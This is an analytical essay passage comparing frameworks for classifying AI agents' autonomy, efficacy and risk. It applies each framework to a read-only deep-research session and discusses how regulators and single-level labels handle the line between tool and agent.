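Thirteen of the 30 products are enterprise platforms, which a company's staff use to build agents for business tasks. These platforms are at L1 to L2 while someone is designing an agent, but often at L3 to L5 once the agent is running, because an event such as a new email can trigger it with nobody present. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, though agents that start automatically can run without approval.

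Deep research doesn't fit the range for chat assistants. Staufer and colleagues cite it as an example of how much autonomy can vary within one product, rating ordinary chat L1 and deep research L3 to L5. Changing modes in the same chat window can therefore raise the level as much as switching from a chat assistant to a browser agent. Staufer and colleagues don't explain the wide range for deep research, but differences in plan review would account for much of it.

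Classification affects how much scrutiny a product gets. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents show "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those. OpenAI has published a system card for deep research, but deep research isn't one of the four, presumably because the Index treats it as part of ChatGPT. A reader who used the Index to find products with such evaluations would miss the system card.

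### One research session under other schemes

Other schemes classify the same kind of work differently. Suppose a user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy, skips the plan and goes to lunch. The system reads public web pages for 20 minutes and returns a report with citations. It has no access to the user's accounts and can't change anything outside its own workspace.

Deep research is the work of an agent by the developers' own definitions. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of the term, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Neither definition requires the system to change anything. But Lassiter and Bent also find that the term has no widely accepted definition, so the companies' versions carry no special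 authority.

**Four stages of automation.** The first widely used scales gave a whole machine one level of automation. Sheridan and Verplank's 1970s scale for undersea robots had ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave designers a way to choose which functions to automate and how far. It divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying it out. The research session automates nearly all of the first two stages. It leaves the third to the user, unless the user simply adopts the report's recommendation, and doesn't automate the fourth.

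Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace it. With a deep-research assistant, the user checks reports instead of reading sources, which takes a different skill.

Applying the model to each step of the run gives a different answer. Choosing which page to open is then a decision, and opening it is an action, so the system handles all four stages dozens of times in a single run. This is much the same disagreement as the one between Karnofsky and Gwern. The four stages are most useful once everyone agrees that the task being classified is the user's task.

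*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives each system an "agentic profile" by rating it on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and efficacy is how far a system can affect its environment. Goal complexity is higher for systems that can break a broad objective into subgoals, and generality is higher for those that can handle many kinds of task. The paper profiles AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go), Waymo's self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

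The research session would have high autonomy, fairly high goal complexity and low efficacy. Generality is harder to rate, because the system can research almost any topic but always produces a report. Letting it send email would raise its efficacy and might leave the other three ratings unchanged.

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, names levels of autonomy after the AI's role: tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. A consultant does a substantial part of the work, but only when a person calls on it. That describes the research session well, although one could argue for "expert", the level at which the AI leads and the person gives guidance. Feng and colleagues also have a "consultant" level, but their consultant is the user. The same session could be at level 2 of 5 in the Morris scheme and level 5 of 5 in the Feng scheme.

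A newer scheme, *From Prompts to Context* (2026), has only three levels. A tool follows tight instructions on a limited subtask, a partner helps shape the work under human guidance, and an autonomous agent receives mainly high-level goals and plans the rest. The session belongs at the top level. If the user had stayed to revise the plan and redirect the search, the system would have been closer to a partner.

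Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation by how the user interacts with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further discussion, or only passes back results such as error messages. It counts as augmentation if the user refines the work over several turns, asks for explanations or has Claude check the user's own work. A deep-research session in which the user makes one request and receives a finished report looks like automation.

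This is a sensible way to sort millions of conversations, but it doesn't capture what happens after the conversation ends. By the definition of augmentation used here, it would wrongly count the chemist who reads a single report critically as automating. It would also wrongly count someone as augmenting if they spent ten turns adjusting a report's tone and then forwarded it without checking the facts.

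*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives companies a way to score the risk of the agents they build. It divides agents into seven types and uses deep-research agents as its example of "autonomous agents". But it also has a type called "knowledge assistants", which help users retrieve and synthesise information, and this description fits a deep-research assistant at least as well.

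They then score the system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. The session gets the lowest score for action authority, because it is read-only, and for reversibility. Writing *sᵢ* for the score on dimension *i*, the overall result is roughly

high risk if any *sᵢ* = 3, or if the system is at L5

medium risk if the highest *sᵢ* is 2

low risk if every *sᵢ* = 1

Liu and colleagues also average the scores, with a cut-off of 1.5 between low and medium risk. The average never changes the result, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is above 1, and any score above 1 already rules out low risk.

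The highest score on any dimension sets the overall risk level, so a single judgement can move a session from medium to high. Systems with access to "cross-domain or third-party systems" score 3 on "system reach". If loading a public web page counts as access, every deep-research session is high-risk. Otherwise, a session could be medium-risk, provided the user can step in during the run and no other dimension scores a 3.

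### The verdicts compared

The placements in this table are inferences from each scheme's definitions, except for the range of L3 to L5 and the label "autonomous agent" in ARC.

| Scheme | What it measures | Where the research session falls | Tool or agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | Autonomy, planning, write access and generality, all required | Fails on write access | Not an agent |
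| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L3 to L5, according to the Index | High autonomy, no verdict on agency |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | How much of each stage the machine does | Acquires and analyses; doesn't act | Closer to a tool |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four separate properties | High autonomy, low efficacy | Mixed |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Consultant, perhaps expert | Closer to a tool |
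| *From Prompts to Context* | How much people specify | Top level of three | Agent |
| Economic Index | The pattern of the conversation | One instruction, one product | Automation |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of agent and level of risk | "Autonomous agent", medium or high risk | Agent |

The second column accounts for most of the disagreement. The session scores high in schemes that measure how little the user does during the run, and low in schemes that measure what the system can change. The schemes are mostly consistent about the facts of the session but differ on which of those facts the word "agent" should refer to.

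*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses a single scale whose levels rise as the user provides less input and the developer writes less of the code that determines what happens next. The research session would rank fairly high, since the model picks its own steps after a single request. But a system that reads about flights and one that books them would rank the same if they had the same amount of user input and fixed code.

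The way a scheme combines its measures matters too. Let *xⱼ* be a system's score on criterion *j*, and *tⱼ* the minimum for that criterion. The Index counts a system as an agent if

*xⱼ* ≥ *tⱼ* for every *j*

so one low score is enough to exclude it. ARC works the other way round, because one score of 3 is enough to put a system in the top risk tier. A system that scores low on everything, such as a spelling checker, gets a similar verdict from both, as does one that scores high on everything. Deep research has high autonomy and little power to change things, and this is exactly the kind of uneven profile on which the two rules disagree.

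Both rules make sense for their purposes. Staufer and colleagues wanted a short list of systems that nearly everyone would call agents, so they set strict criteria for inclusion. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop a company from hiding one serious risk behind eleven low scores. Either verdict may be misleading if used for another purpose.

### Regulators and the line between tool and agent

A legal definition could make much of this debate unnecessary, but the main rules that Liu and colleagues review don't distinguish tools from agents. They report that US banking guidance on model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, citing two Federal Reserve letters, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2. The older letter dates from 2011, so the exclusion presumably comes from the newer one. Because the exclusion applies to all generative AI, the guidance doesn't cover a bank's deep-research assistant, whether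 the bank calls it a tool or an agent.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the EU's AI Act doesn't address agents specifically, because the EU adopted it before they became common. The Act can still cover agents, since its definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy. Its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, so a company that used deep research to assess job applicants might have to meet requirements that wouldn't apply if it used the same product to study its market. Liu and colleagues review mostly American, European and international frameworks, and a regulator elsewhere may have made a distinction that they don't mention.

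Self-driving cars show what can go wrong when regulators adopt a scale of levels. The car industry uses a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers, in which a person must be ready to take over from a Level 3 car. *INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, points out that in one scale for ships, a Level 3 vessel has no such person. Some US states have put the car industry's levels into law. But when the UK Parliament debated a bill on automated vehicles, the minister responsible said that the levels weren't precise enough for technical standards. A law on AI agents that referred to "Level 3" would need to name the scale and the edition, and any ambiguities in that scale would still carry over into the law.

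### One label or a profile

Porter and colleagues argue against assigning a system a single level. Their INSYTE framework rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, including how precisely its designers specified its behaviour, how varied its environment is, and how much people intervene and oversee it. The ratings are plotted on a chart with eight axes. They think a single level combines unrelated characteristics and makes a system easy to misrepresent. A company can present a product as low-risk because its level of autonomy is low, even if it works in an unpredictable environment. Marketing can also exaggerate. Tesla calls a Level 2 system "Autopilot", and the name has led people to overestimate the system's safety.

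Deep research supports the case for describing autonomy and efficacy separately. Calling a read-only deep-research tool an "autonomous agent" suggests that it can act on the world in ways it can't, while calling it an "assistant" suggests that a person is more involved than they may be. Describing it as high in autonomy and low in efficacy takes a few more words but avoids both mistakes.

The best argument for a label is that people often have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a foundation should fund a project or whether a law applies. With six levels on eight dimensions, INSYTE allows 6⁸ patterns, or about 1.7 million, and nobody can write a separate rule for each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want gradations because without them, regulators may impose the same requirements on very different agents, which burdens the harmless ones and leaves gaps in oversight of the others. Even with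 gradations, somebody has to decide where on each dimension the requirements begin.

A profile also requires judgement. Two assessors who disagree about whether reading a website counts as access to it will produce different profiles, just as they would have chosen different labels. But the profile shows which score they disagree on, so a third person can review that score.

It therefore seems sensible to profile a product first, then derive a label from the profile for a stated purpose. A rule about unauthorised purchases could depend on write access alone, whereas a rule about unsupervised work would have to include the level of user involvement. Whoever applies the label should also publish the scores behind it. The Index's list of candidates shows which products were included but not which test each of the others failed, so a reader who looks up an excluded product can't tell whether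 it lacks write access, attracts too few searches or only writes code.
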